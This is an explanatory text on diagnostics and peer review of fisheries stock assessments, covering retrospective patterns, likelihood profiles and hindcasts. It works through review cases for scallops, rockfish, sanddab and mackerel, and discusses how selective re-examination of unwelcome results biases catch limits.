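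A model can pass a test on some data and fail it on other data. In an assessment of North Atlantic shortfin mako sharks, every abundance series passed the runs test, but the average lengths from one fishing fleet failed because the residuals stayed on the same side of zero for years between 2002 and 2011. Even a good fit to all the data would have been weak evidence for the model, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any data. In the scallop models, for example, natural mortality could change every year, so errors in the surveys could show up as changes in mortality.

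### Retrospective analysis and Mohn's rho

In a retrospective analysis, the analyst deletes the latest year of data and reruns the model, then deletes another year and reruns it, often five or more times. Each shortened run estimates the stock in its own last year, which is the estimate managers would have received at the time. The analyst compares this with the full run's estimate for the same year. The result is bad if the estimates differ systematically, such as when every shortened run estimates a larger stock than the full run does.

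Mohn's rho is the average relative size of that shift:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{X_{T-t}-\hat{X}_{T-t}}{\hat{X}_{T-t}}$$

Here $T$ is the last year of the full run and $h$ is the number of shortened runs. $X_{T-t}$ is the estimate for year $T-t$ from the run that ends in that year, and $\hat{X}_{T-t}$ is the full run's estimate for the same year.

Suppose three shortened runs estimate end-year biomass at 120, 130 and 110 thousand tonnes, and the full run puts each of those years at 100. The relative differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so rho is 0.2. If the full run estimates current biomass at 90, an analyst who expects the same overestimate again can divide by one plus rho:

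$$\frac{90}{1+0.2} = 75$$

An overfishing limit proportional to biomass would fall by a sixth. A positive rho for biomass is more worrying than a negative one, because it means past catch advice was probably too high. A rho near zero doesn't rule out large errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Carvalho and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from simulations that a rho for spawning biomass is undesirable if it falls outside −0.15 to 0.20 in longer-lived species, or −0.22 to 0.30 in shorter-lived ones. Management agencies have used these limits to choose between models. But in *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues point to later work showing that the limits are not universal. Even a correct model can produce a nonzero rho, and in simulations neither the size nor the sign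 of rho matched the error in the final year's biomass.

That last finding raises a problem for correcting an estimate by dividing it. *Evaluating the Consequences of Adjusting Stock Assessment Estimates of Abundance* points out that the adjustment assumes that it brings the estimate closer to the truth and that the pattern will continue. Neither assumption has to hold. Rho compares the model with a later version of itself, and both versions may be wrong.

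The scallop assessment shows how much can depend on the second assumption. For the parts of Georges Bank that managers had closed to fishing for long periods, Chang and Hart reported a rho of 0.40 for biomass, outside both ranges in the rule of thumb. Dividing their 2023 estimate of 28,883 tonnes of scallop meat by 1.4 would have cut it to about 20,600. But the overestimates were largest in 2016 to 2018, after exceptionally large groups of young scallops had appeared, and the pattern disappeared after 2019 as more data on those scallops came in. The adjustment would therefore probably have corrected an error the model was no longer making. The Atlantic Sea Scallop Research Track Working Group's *Atlantic Sea Scallop Research Track Assessment 2025* (2025) reported "no serious retrospective patterns" in any region, so anyone who read only that summary would not have known to ask about the 0.40.

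*Rose vs. Rho* compares the adjustment with Rose, an alternative in which analysts replace the model with several that do not show the pattern. Rose takes a lot of time and can produce very different histories of the stock. Dividing by rho is quick but leaves a break in the series. In the invented example, biomass falls from 100 to 75 in a year in the adjusted series, although the model estimated a fall to 90. Neither approach finds the cause of the pattern. The paper suggests using Rose where time and expertise are plentiful and rho elsewhere. It also suggests that managers who use rho consider changing their safety margin to allow for the difference.

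Some bodies have written rules for deciding whether to adjust. ASMFC, the commission through which Atlantic states manage shared fisheries, gives its analysts a decision tree for recommending whether to adjust (ASMFC 2024). The tree has separate reference values for species that live less than 15 years and those that live longer, and it leaves unclear cases to the analysts' judgement. A panel can reasonably ask for both the adjusted and unadjusted figures, and for the individual differences that are averaged to give rho. Unlike the average, the individual differences show whether the problem is still present in the latest years.

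### Likelihood profiles and the scale of the stock

Surveys are usually better at measuring a trend than a total. A survey result $I$ is the number of fish $N$ multiplied by the catchability $q$, the share of them that the survey catches:

$$I = qN$$

Doubling $N$ and halving $q$ leaves the predicted survey result unchanged, so the model needs other evidence to determine the absolute number, such as the effect of known catches or the ages of the fish. A likelihood profile shows which evidence determines it. The analyst fixes a quantity that sets the scale, reruns the model at a range of values for it, and records how much worse the model fits each data source. Analysts often use the number of young fish that an unfished stock would produce, but current biomass is easier to follow in an example.

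Here is an invented profile for Gray Bank sole. The first three rows of results are in units of log-likelihood, and higher numbers mean a worse fit.

| Biomass fixed at (tonnes) | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, compared with its own best fit | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ages, compared with their own best fit | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Both together, compared with the best total | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
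| Estimated decline over ten years | 31% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 29% |

All five runs show the stock falling by about 30 percent, so the trend is well estimated, but the scale is not. By convention, a stock size lies inside the 95 percent confidence interval if its total is within about 1.9 units of the best one, and here that includes every stock size in the table. With the mortality rates used earlier, the overfishing limit would be anywhere from about 990 to 2,310 tonnes.

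The table also shows that 10,000 tonnes is a compromise. The survey fits best at 14,000 tonnes or more, and the age data at 6,000 or less. The profile can't show which source is wrong, or whether either is, since a false assumption about growth could produce the same conflict. Dropping one source would remove the conflict, but Carvalho and colleagues warn that this leaves any faulty assumption in place. In the mako assessment, they found that the best estimate of scale was partly a compromise between conflicting signals from different catch-rate series.

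A follow-up test checks whether catches alone can explain the trend. The analyst removes the age and length data and holds the yearly supply of young fish to its expected level. If this simpler model fits an abundance series that has both fallen and risen, fishing probably drives the changes in the stock, and the series contains information about absolute numbers. A poor fit has several possible causes, including an unsteady supply of young fish, catches too small to affect the stock and a survey that does not track abundance. For the mako, the simpler model reproduced the general decline but estimated more spawning biomass than the full model did. The estimated biomass therefore depended on whether the model let the supply of young sharks vary.

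The range of a profile matters too. Chang and Hart profiled average natural mortality for Mid-Atlantic scallops from 0.15 to 0.5, and the best fit was at 0.5, the top of the range, so they had not found where the fit would start to worsen. They chose 0.4 because it was close to a separate estimate based on the scallops' life history. The choice is defensible, but it rests more on the biology than on the profile.

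### Changing assumptions and checking the biology

In a sensitivity run, analysts change an assumption and compare the results with those of the base model, the version they recommend. The result is bad if a reasonable change moves the estimate of the stock across a reference point.

One of the scallop runs came close to this. Chang and Hart put new data into the previous model of the closed areas and kept its assumptions about which sizes the fleet catches. The biomass estimate barely changed, but estimated fishing mortality in the final year was roughly 0.31, about 35 percent lower than the new model's 0.47. The reference point for Georges Bank as a whole was 0.36, between the two. The old assumptions fitted the sizes in the catch poorly, which is a good reason to prefer the new ones, but a panel should know how much the fishing mortality estimate depends on this choice.

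Sensitivity runs cover only the alternatives someone thought of, so they would miss a change of survey vessel that nobody suspected. Runs that change one assumption at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination. Sensitivity runs are still a better guide to uncertainty than the model's own standard errors, which Chang and Hart say are too small in their case.

Some models fit the data well but make no biological sense. When Chang and Hart let natural mortality vary with size in the closed areas, the biomass estimates moved slightly closer to the dredge survey. But the run estimated a rate above 3 for young scallops in 1975, which means fewer than 5 percent would have survived the year, and Chang and Hart rejected the run as unrealistic. In the open areas of Georges Bank, they accepted an average rate of 2.37 for the smallest scallops in 2015, or about 9 percent survival. The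 two rates are not very different, but outside evidence supported the second. Surveys had found a huge group of young scallops in 2014, and much of it was missing in later years.

Plausibility checks depend on what biologists already believe, so an old mistake can survive them. They also let analysts discard an inconvenient model run by calling it unrealistic. A reviewer can ask for evidence from outside the model. *Summary Report of the Atlantic Scallop Research Track Stock Assessment Peer Review* (Miller, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such evidence for higher natural mortality in the Mid-Atlantic. Large scallops had become scarce off Virginia when there was almost no fishing, and the water had warmed.

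### Predicting held-back observations

Analysts can check a model's forecast of the next survey, but not its forecast of biomass, because nobody observes the true biomass. In a hindcast, they hold back the latest observations, fit the model to the rest and predict what the survey found, much as AI evaluators keep test items out of a model's training data.

The usual score is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the model's average error by the error from simply predicting last year's value again. Suppose a survey index goes from 100 to 110, 95 and 105. Repeating the previous value gives errors of 10, 15 and 10. If the model, refitted each year, predicts 104, 101 and 98, its errors are 6, 6 and 7:

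$$\text{MASE} = \frac{6+6+7}{10+15+10} \approx 0.54$$

A score above 1 means that the model predicts worse than the simple rule. (Analysts normally calculate the score on logarithms for an abundance index, which changes the figures slightly.)

A good score shows that the model can follow the survey, but the model may still have the wrong number of fish, because a wrong catchability in $I = qN$ can offset a wrong total here too. With only three held-back years, the score also depends heavily on luck. And accuracy one year ahead is weak evidence of accuracy in the fifth year of a projection.

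The test is more useful when the model fails it. The scallop analysts compared past one-year projections with later observations and found a consistent bias. They attributed the bias to natural mortality rates that were too low in the projection model. Miller and colleagues accepted the explanation but were surprised that nobody had put the higher rates into the model to see whether the bias went away.

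### How much the tests catch

Kapur and colleagues measured how well these tests work by simulating fish populations whose true state they knew. They created 96 versions, with heavy or light fishing and a steadier or more variable supply of young fish, and based some of the biology on Pacific cod. They then fitted assessment models, some correct and others with wrong values for growth, natural mortality, the stock's resilience or the sizes that the fishery catches. They chose errors large enough to change the final-year estimate of how depleted the stock was by 10 percent.

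A surprising number of the wrong models passed individual tests, but nearly all the models that failed several tests were wrong. Repeated failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. A panel that reads many tests should still expect some false alarms, because at the usual 5 percent level a correct model fails one test in 20 on average. The tests worked best for heavily fished stocks with a steady supply of young fish, probably because the surveys then contained clearer rises and falls. A panel should therefore be less reassured when a model of a lightly fished stock passes every test.

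### The Atlantic sea scallop review of April 2025

The scallop panel met in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from April 21 to 24, 2025. NOAA Fisheries' *Atlantic Scallop* (2025) lists the panel's members as Thomas Miller (chair), Yong Chen, Noel Cadigan and Martin Cryer. Miller and Chen sat on the Mid-Atlantic council's SSC, Cadigan came from Canada and Cryer from New Zealand. The report's title page lists Chen, Cadigan and Cryer as contractors of the Center for Independent Experts. The panel reviewed the work of a nine-member group that had met 16 times since January 2023.

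The agenda set aside time on the third and fourth mornings for "homework", the analyses that a panel requests during a meeting. Results from the dredge survey on the open part of Georges Bank had fluctuated in ways that the model did not follow, and the panel wondered whether a few huge catches were responsible. Members of the working group analyzed the catches during the meeting and found them extremely patchy. The panel then recommended trying geometric means, which give less weight to extreme catches. For tows of 10, 10, 10 and 1,000 scallops, the ordinary mean is about 258 and the geometric mean about 32. Using geometric means would steady the trend, but analysts could no longer estimate the total by multiplying the average by the area of the seabed.

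The panel also asked for estimates of how many young scallops each spawner produced, and received them. A chart supplied at the meeting showed that Mid-Atlantic recruitment (the supply of young scallops) had been 59 percent lower in 2016 to 2021 than the analysts' equation predicted, which was why they had scaled recruitment down when calculating the reference points. The panel then asked for evidence that the projection model behaved like the assessment model, and the analysts showed earlier comparisons in which the two agreed closely.

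None of this changed the base models, and Miller and colleagues record no new run of them during the meeting. They judged that the working group had fully met five of its nine terms of reference and partly met the four on surveys, the model, reference points and projections. They still considered the models a reliable basis for management advice. Their main complaint was about documentation. The group had presented its recommended model first, with few alternatives, and the panel could not follow how the group had arrived at it from the previous assessment. The group may have cut its material because reviewers of that assessment had complained of receiving too much.

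The largest question the panel left open was about scale. The surveys tended to show more scallops than the models did, and on the open part of Georges Bank, one camera survey showed about 60 percent more. The panel could not tell whether the survey estimates were too high or the model's too low, and said that more likelihood profiles might have helped. It did not comment on the rho of 0.40.

Its warning about the reference points went further. Fishing mortality in 2023 was 0.47 on Georges Bank, above that region's limit of 0.36, but 0.33 for the whole stock, below the combined limit of 0.49. A single limit could therefore miss overfishing on Georges Bank. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Response to Terms of Reference* (2025) records that the council's SSC asked in August for catch limits calculated both ways. In October, the scallop team put the 2026 acceptable biological catch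 at 15,412 tonnes with the combined limit and 13,016 with the Georges Bank limit. The team recommended the higher figure. The lower one would have required a change to the council's rules, and the team expected the fleet to catch less than either.

By October the team had also made the change to the projection model that the panel had missed in April. Higher natural mortality and revised recruitment lowered the projected biomass one year ahead by about 19 percent in the Mid-Atlantic and 4 percent elsewhere. The team also corrected the assessment's equations for converting shell height to meat weight, although the panel had not raised the problem. The equations used 2010 as their baseline, the year with the lowest meat yield in the Georges Bank series, so applying them to the 2025 surveys would probably have underestimated the biomass.

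The panel could make some of its criticisms from the written papers alone. It could see that the Mid-Atlantic model switched between four growth patterns, sometimes after a single year, and question whether scallops really grow that way. Checking the arithmetic also reveals an error in the panel's own report, which puts the threshold for calling the whole stock overfished at 41,707 tonnes, half the biomass target for Georges Bank alone. The working group puts it at 46,641 tonnes, half the combined target. The stock was above both thresholds.

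The panel could learn about the patchy catches only from people who had the tow-by-tow data and knew how to use them. Someone would have had to run the programs to produce further profiles or an updated projection. The panel's report lists a technical description of the assessment program among its materials, but no code. Even with the code, the panel might not have been able to run the program, because it depends on ADMB, software that nobody develops any longer, and some panel members were already struggling to get old ADMB code to work.

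Reviewers can do more by themselves when an assessment uses Stock Synthesis, a widely shared program. *The R package ss3diags*, from the government's Pacific Islands science center (PIFSC), gives step-by-step instructions for restarts, retrospective analyses, profiles and hindcasts. With the input files, a reviewer could run them all before the meeting. The scallop panel depended on the analysts for new runs, but it had their papers two weeks in advance and held a planning call on April 16. If the panel had requested the profiles and the updated projection then, the analysts would have had several more days to run them.

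## Accepting or rejecting a model

The diagnostic tests alone do not determine whether a model should be accepted, so reviewers have to judge how much failure they can tolerate. *When are model-based stock assessments rejected for use in management* (Punt et al., 2020) compares how seven jurisdictions make this judgment. It describes the statistics and plots that reviewers can use and summarizes several cases in which reviewers rejected an assessment. The cases are a selection, so they show why reviewers reject models but not how often. Almost none of the jurisdictions had explicit rules for rejecting a model, and the paper recommends ways to make the decision less subjective.

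The Pacific council's SSC sorts assessments into three categories, from full age-structured models (category 1) down to methods that use little more than catches (category 3), and applies a larger safety margin to weaker categories. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *September 2013 SSC Minutes* (2013) record that the committee put aurora rockfish in category 1 although the results were very sensitive to the assumed natural mortality. It put two species of thornyhead in category 2, noting that small changes in assumptions affected the models and that age data were lacking. Eight years earlier, it had refused to base catch limits on a model of vermilion rockfish, largely because the model was too sensitive. These verdicts may all be right, since some models are more sensitive than others, but the committee cited no numerical cutoff between these outcomes.

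Some members of a panel that reviewed Pacific mackerel in 2015 said they had worked out their own procedure. They started with red flags, such as an impossible survey catchability or a data set that the analysts had left out. They then looked for signs that the model's structure was wrong, asked whether the analysts had tried enough alternatives, and considered the weighting of the data last. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Mackerel Stock Assessment Review (STAR) Panel Meeting Report* (2015) notes that the terms of reference did not cover how to identify the main issues. A commissioner could easily add a sequence of checks like this one to the terms. Fixed pass marks are riskier, because a panel bound by the usual limits for Mohn's rho, for instance, would sometimes have to reject a sound model.

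### Vermilion rockfish: too sensitive to use

In May 2005, a panel in Long Beach reviewed the first assessment of vermilion rockfish off California. The analyst had no scientific survey, only catches, fish lengths and the catch rates of fishing trips. Genetic research had also just indicated that vermilion rockfish were two species, and the analyst could not separate them in the data.

The results of the vermilion rockfish assessment depended on choices that should have mattered much less. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Vermilion Rockfish STAR Panel Report* (2005), these included the model's starting year, the year from which it estimated the supply of young fish, and the shape of the curve linking spawners to their young. Depending on the combination, estimates of the current stock ranged from 1 percent to more than 200 percent of its unfished size. One recreational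 catch rate, for the north in 1997, was seven times the previous year's. The panel ran out of time to investigate that jump, which came in a year of extreme El Niño conditions and new fishing rules.

The panel could not choose a base model, so it accepted a pair of models for each half of the coast to mark the likely range. The range was 41 to 89 percent of unfished biomass in the north and 30 to 88 percent in the south. The panel argued that this was progress because any figure from 0 to 100 percent had been plausible before the assessment. It concluded that the stock was probably not overfished and that the assessment was the best information available.

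The SSC was harder to satisfy. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Draft September 2005 SSC Minutes* (2005) record its objections that a few extreme recent values seemed to be driving the upward trend and that the model showed "extreme sensitivity to what should be innocuous changes". The committee agreed that the assessment was the best available science but did not endorse it for setting catch limits. Vermilion rockfish was already in a group of data-poor species under restrictive management, and the committee doubted that this assessment could justify removing it from that group.

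The assessment could therefore meet the legal standard without being fit for use. "Best available" means best compared with whatever else exists, and a first assessment has few alternatives. The committee was also asking whether the assessment's numbers were good enough to replace a cautious arrangement that did not depend on them.

The committee thought the problems could not be solved at the time and suggested a simpler model for a later attempt. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Vermilion and Sunset Rockfishes Stock Assessment Review (STAR) Panel Report* (2021) covers new assessments from July 2021, which treated the fish as a pair of species. Cieri (2021), an independent reviewer, called them a vast improvement on past attempts with poor data.

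### Pacific sanddab: good enough for one question

Pacific sanddab, a small flatfish, had its first full assessment in 2013. The base model put spawning biomass at 96 percent of its unfished level, against a target of 25 percent. But the trawl surveys indicated 4 to 22 times as many tonnes of sanddab as the model did, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Sanddab Stock Assessment Review (STAR) Panel Report* (2013).

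The model could match the main survey only if catchability, the $q$ in $I = qN$, was about 19, which would mean the survey found 19 sanddab for every one in the water. During the week, the panel had the analysts drop the data on fish length at each age, and $q$ fell to 4.2. This showed which data most influenced the model's estimate of stock size, but 4.2 is still far too high. Neither the panel nor the analysts trusted the model's biomass estimate.

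The SSC recommended against using the assessment to set catch limits but accepted the evidence that the stock was well above its target. This partial acceptance makes sense because an error in the model's scale can affect catch limits more than stock status. An overfishing limit is proportional to the number of fish, so it is wrong by the same factor as the scale. Stock status is the ratio of current to unfished biomass, so an error in scale can largely cancel out. The Gray Bank profile also had an uncertain scale but a well-estimated decline.

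A ratio from a faulty model still needs support from other evidence. Every model run that the panel saw showed a healthy stock. If the surveys were right and the model was wrong, there were many more sanddab than the model estimated and the fleet was taking only a small share of them, so the conclusion still held. If the surveys had found fewer fish than the model, the committee could not have been so confident about the stock's status.

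### Pacific mackerel: accepted with a larger margin

The mackerel review panel, chaired by André Punt, met in La Jolla in April 2015 and could not find a model it was willing to defend. The Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC) accepted one anyway.

The difficulty was again the scale of the stock estimate. If the model assumed that the fleet caught old mackerel as readily as middle-aged ones, an acoustic survey appeared to be detecting roughly the whole stock, although a sizable part lived outside the survey area. If the model allowed for the fleet missing the oldest fish, it fitted the data much better, by about 40 units of log-likelihood. But the result was less believable, because it put the stock in the billions of tons and implied that the survey had detected less than 1 percent of it.

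The analysts proposed an interim model that left out the acoustic survey. It passed the restart test but failed the retrospective test badly. A run ending in 2009 estimated that year's biomass at 485,135 tonnes, more than seven times the full run's estimate of 66,763 tonnes.

In June, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's Scientific and Statistical Committee endorsed this model as the best available information, while acknowledging its problems with scale. The committee's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Pacific Mackerel Assessment and Management Measures* (2015) sets the overfishing limit for 2015–16 at 25,291 tonnes. Because of the retrospective pattern, the committee moved the stock from category 1 to category 2, which doubled sigma, the assumed spread of the errors in the overfishing limit, to 0.72.

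In the slides *Pacific mackerel (Scomber japonicus) stock assessment for USA management* (Crone and Hill, 2015), the acceptable biological catch at a 45 percent risk of exceeding the true limit was 23,104 tonnes in category 2 and would have been 24,173 in category 1. Category 2 therefore nearly doubled the margin below the overfishing limit, from 1,118 tonnes to 2,187. This margin was larger than the one used after the 2011 assessment, but not larger than the previous season's. The 2014–15 limits in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Coastal Pelagic Species Fisheries; Annual Specifications* (2015) already have the same ratio of acceptable catch to overfishing limit.

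Even the larger margin was small compared with the error it was meant to cover. If the model was still overestimating the stock by only 25 percent, the true overfishing limit was about 20,200 tonnes, well below the acceptable biological catch. The margin probably didn't change the planned catch either. A separate rule, which leaves the first 18,200 tonnes of mackerel out of the calculation, gave a harvest guideline of 21,469 tonnes. That was below both versions of the acceptable biological catch, and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed a catch target 1,000 tonnes below the guideline. A reviewer who accepts a weak model on the condition that the margin is increased should check that the new margin is large enough for the known fault and that it lowers the catch.

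### What replaces a rejected model

When the SSC rejected the vermilion rockfish and sanddab models, the council could keep its existing arrangements. Vermilion rockfish stayed in its restricted group, and the sanddab limit still came from a method the council had used before. Going back was harder for mackerel, because the 2011 model had a milder form of the same retrospective pattern. This may help explain why the committee accepted a mackerel model that the panel would not defend.

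There are four broad kinds of fall-back advice, each with its own weakness. The easiest is to keep the last accepted advice, either by repeating the old catch limit or by projecting the old model forward with recent catches. At Gray Bank, the limit would stay at 1,400 tonnes. This works for a year or two if the old model was sound, but the advice gradually becomes a poorer match for the actual state of the stock.

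Another option is to adjust the catch in proportion to the survey index. If the average of the last few surveys is 20 percent below the average of the few before them, the council cuts the catch from 1,400 tonnes to 1,120. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the total number of fish, which is useful when scale is the problem, but it does require a consistent survey. If the new Gray Bank vessel catches twice as many sole as the old one, the index will jump when the vessel changes, and the rule will raise the catch even if there are no more sole than before.

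Without a usable survey, analysts can work from the catch history. The crudest method sets the catch limit near the average of past catches. The sanddab limit came from a more elaborate method, depletion-based stock reduction analysis (DB-SRA). The analyst assumes how productive the stock is and how far fishing has reduced it, then calculates the original stock size that would fit those assumptions and the recorded catches. This gives a limit from very little data, but it can't detect that the stock is in trouble, because the stock's present state is one of the assumptions.

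Finally, the analysts can use a simpler population model, such as one that tracks total biomass and ignores the ages of the fish. It has fewer parameters to confuse with one another and will often converge where the full model did not. But it still depends on the same catch and survey data, so if the full model failed because those data were unreliable, the simpler one may only hide the problem.

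The Northeast requires analysts to prepare a fall-back, often called a "plan B", before the review. Without one, a panel that rejects a model leaves the council with a deadline and no basis for a catch limit, which puts pressure on the panel to accept almost any model. With a plan B, the panel can ask whether the model is better than the survey rule that would replace it, rather than just whether the model is good. Choosing the fall-back in advance also prevents anyone from picking it because of the catch limit it produces. After a rejection, everyone knows roughly how much each option would let the boats catch, and there may be no time to review the choice.

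A simpler method can allow too much fishing. Suppose the true Gray Bank stock is 6,000 tonnes, the low end of the profile. The overfishing limit is then about 990 tonnes, and a fall-back based on average catches of 1,400 tonnes would exceed it by about 40 percent. Average catches are a safe guide if fishing has been light but not if it has been too heavy for years, and it usually takes an assessment to find out which is the case. Overfishing limits for rougheye rockfish on the Pacific coast used to come from DB-SRA, a simpler method, but the stock's first full assessment in 2013 found that fishing had been close to or above the maximum sustainable rate since the mid-1980s, including four of the last ten years. The simpler method had not kept fishing rates low, though this doesn't prove that the old limits were too high, since boats may have exceeded them.

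Panels should therefore ask for the catch limits from both the model and the fall-back method, and for the conditions under which the fall-back's limit would be too high. A larger safety margin for simpler methods helps only if it covers errors like the one at Gray Bank.

### How the safety margin is calculated

The margin itself depends on how reviewers and councils choose which results to question. The earlier Gray Bank calculation, in a form that fits any stock, is:

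$$\text{ABC} = \text{OFL} \times e^{\,z\sigma}$$

Here $P^*$ is the risk of exceeding the true overfishing limit that the council accepts, and $z$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with probability $P^*$ below it, which is −0.1257 for 45 percent and −0.2533 for 40 percent. For an overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes and a sigma of 0.5:

$$1{,}000 \times e^{-0.1257 \times 0.5} \approx 939 \text{ tonnes} \qquad (P^* = 45\%)$$

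$$1{,}000 \times e^{-0.2533 \times 0.5} \approx 881 \text{ tonnes} \qquad (P^* = 40\%)$$

The margin is 61 tonnes in the first case and 119 in the second. Satterthwaite (2023) prints 0.945 for the first multiplier in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, but the formula gives 0.939. He chose a sigma of 0.5 because it is the Pacific council's default for category 1, and he chose these two risk levels because the council uses them most.

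The calculation assumes that assessments are as likely to overestimate the limit as to underestimate it. The margin is only 61 tonnes, so even a small error in this assumption could change the result.

### Re-examining only the unwelcome results

Satterthwaite argues that the assumption can fail even if every assessment is unbiased. He compares the problem to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because people are good at finding reasons for the choice that suits them. A stock assessment also offers many defensible choices, and reviewers may look harder for faults when the result would close a fishery.

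Satterthwaite sees ways this could happen at every stage. The government's scheme for deciding which stocks to assess next gives a higher score to those last found in poor condition, so a falsely low result is more likely to be rechecked than a falsely high one. In 2013, the Pacific council considered a proposal to accept certain simpler assessments if they showed a healthy stock, but not to use them to declare a stock overfished. Councils also have to adopt an assessment before it takes effect, and in 2022 people representing commercial or recreational fishing held 54 of their 72 appointed seats. Satterthwaite does not treat this as proof of bias, but he cites a voting member of the Pacific council who said it was logical to give pessimistic assessments more attention because managers and fishers need confidence in the results.

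The council member has a point. Wrongly closing a fishery does immediate harm to people who can't easily recover from it, and the federal guidelines tie the amount of review to the importance of the decision. But a falsely high estimate also does harm later, and nobody at the meeting has a reason to complain about it.

To see how large the bias could be, Satterthwaite split the error in each assessment into two parts:

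$$\log\left(\frac{\text{OFL}_{\text{true}}}{\text{OFL}_{\text{assessed}}}\right) = \epsilon_s + \epsilon_a, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_a^2$$

$\epsilon_s$ is the error shared by every assessment of a stock, such as the error from a wrong natural mortality rate that every analyst accepts. $\epsilon_a$ is specific to one assessment and comes from choices about which data to use and how to weight them. Both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$. Satterthwaite held the total standard deviation, $\sigma$, at 0.5 and varied the assessment-specific share of the variance from 0 to 100 percent.

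He then simulated two million assessments, enough to make the effect of chance small, and had some of them redone. A redone assessment kept its old $\epsilon_s$ and drew a new $\epsilon_a$. Redoing assessments picked at random changed nothing. Redoing the least accurate ones, whether their estimates were too high or too low, narrowed the spread of errors slightly and left the median at 1. When he redid only those that had underestimated the limit the most, the whole set became too optimistic, although each new assessment was as likely to err in one direction as in the other.

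An example with 100 stocks shows why. Suppose that all the error is specific to the assessment and that the council accepts a 45 percent risk of setting a stock's acceptable biological catch above the true overfishing limit. It should expect to do so for 45 stocks. Reviewers then send back the 10 assessments that most underestimated the limit. These 10 stocks had catch limits that were much too low, so none of them was among the 45. Each gets a fresh error when it is reassessed, and on average 4.5 of them end up with a catch limit that is too high. This raises the expected total to 49.5, close to the 50 expected from the original assessments with no safety margin.

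Satterthwaite's main result is that if most of the error is specific to the assessment, redoing about 10 percent of assessments introduces a bias larger than the 45 percent margin can offset. If half the variance is specific, the figure is about 20 percent. It is higher because redone assessments repeat part of their old underestimate. Solving his equations with the corrected multiplier of 0.939 gives about 11 percent when all the error is specific and about 25 percent when half is. He considers a high specific share more realistic for the sigmas that councils use, because analysts estimate sigma by comparing repeated assessments of the same stock. Such a comparison does not reveal an error that every assessment shares.

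Satterthwaite also simulated a council that compares each new assessment with the previous one for the same stock and questions large drops in the overfishing limit. This produced a similar bias when the true limit had changed little between assessments. The bias was smaller when the stock had changed a lot, because many of the drops were real. The risk is therefore greatest for long-lived fish that are assessed often.

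The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. The developer in our example has promised safeguards once its model can break into 20 of 40 practice networks. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of breaking into each one. It will reach 20 in about 56 percent of tests. If the developer repeats the test whenever the model reaches the threshold, and uses the second score, the safeguards will apply only about 32 percent of the time. This happens even though each test is fair and the developer may sincerely believe that a result with such consequences should be checked.

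### How much weight the simulation can bear

The simulation shows that selective scrutiny can cause a bias of this size, but not how often councils or reviewers engage in it. Satterthwaite says finding out would take a long search through unpublished records and some guesswork about people's motives. Studies that compared successive assessments of the same stocks found no sign of bias, though he notes that the same pressures could have affected every assessment in the series.

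Satterthwaite also assumed that reviewers can pick out exactly the assessments that underestimate the limit by the most. Real reviewers have some skill but not that much, so the true effect should lie between his results for perfect and random selection. But he let each redone assessment err in either direction, so the bias could be worse than in the simulation if reviewers ask for a change because they expect it to raise the estimate. Fleets often catch less than the limit allows, so an acceptable biological catch above the true overfishing limit does not always lead to overfishing. Satterthwaite thinks a bias of a few percent may be tolerable compared with the other uncertainties.

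The three Pacific cases do not fit the pattern Satterthwaite worries about. The SSC was less willing than the panel to believe the favorable result for vermilion rockfish, and it refused to base catch limits on a model that put sanddab at 96 percent of its unfished level. The mackerel panel objected to a model with a history of overestimating the stock. Satterthwaite, who works for the National Marine Fisheries Service, sat on that panel and was on the committee when he wrote the paper. He acknowledges that surprisingly good results have also faced extra scrutiny. Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of scrutiny is, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers always lean toward larger catches.

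He mostly recommends making decisions before anyone knows the assessment's result. At the start of a cycle, the council should fix which stocks it will assess, where their boundaries lie, which data the analysts may use and what standard reviewers will apply. Anyone requesting a change with a predictable effect on the result, such as dropping a survey that shows a decline, should do so early or not at all. Reviewers should judge the strength of the evidence without considering what it would mean for the catch, and nobody should abandon an assessment because its result is unwelcome. If selective scrutiny happens anyway, the council can enlarge the safety margin to compensate, though it would need a decent estimate of how much had happened.

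Full reporting would help outsiders check an assessment. In 2005, analysts assessing gopher rockfish followed their review panel's advice to leave one catch-rate series out of the final runs, but they also removed all discussion of it from the revised document. The SSC objected that an assessment should include every data source its analysts had considered.

The rule for reopening a finished assessment matters most. The Mid-Atlantic council's SSC will reconsider a recommendation only if new data become available or someone finds an error, and New England has similar limits. Satterthwaite suggests also deciding in advance how large a change must be before a revised assessment replaces the original. A commissioner can have surprising results reviewed again without biasing the set of results, provided that the rule applies equally to changes in either direction. For example, if a 30 percent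 fall in the overfishing limit sends an assessment back to the panel, a 30 percent rise should too.

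## What review recommendations achieve

A review takes months of skilled work, so anyone commissioning one should ask what it is likely to change. The panel may get the analysts to alter the model during the meeting. Its recommendations may shape later research or lead managers to a different decision. The review may also make the estimates more accurate, which is what most people hope for. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, the Gray Bank analysts could follow every recommendation they receive and still overestimate the amount of sole by a third, because nobody on the panel knew that the survey vessel had changed.

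Review reports are good evidence of what happened to individual models. There is less evidence about later research and decisions, and nobody appears to have measured whether review makes stock assessments more accurate.

### Changes to the model during a review

The clearest examples come from panels that met the analysts in person. The sanddab panel had the analysts drop one set of data, which made the model less implausible but did not fix it. The scallop panel left the base models unchanged. A panel can evidently change a model within a week, but these cases don't show how often that happens. Counting the changes would require both the version the analysts brought to each meeting and the final version, and a published assessment may describe only the final one.

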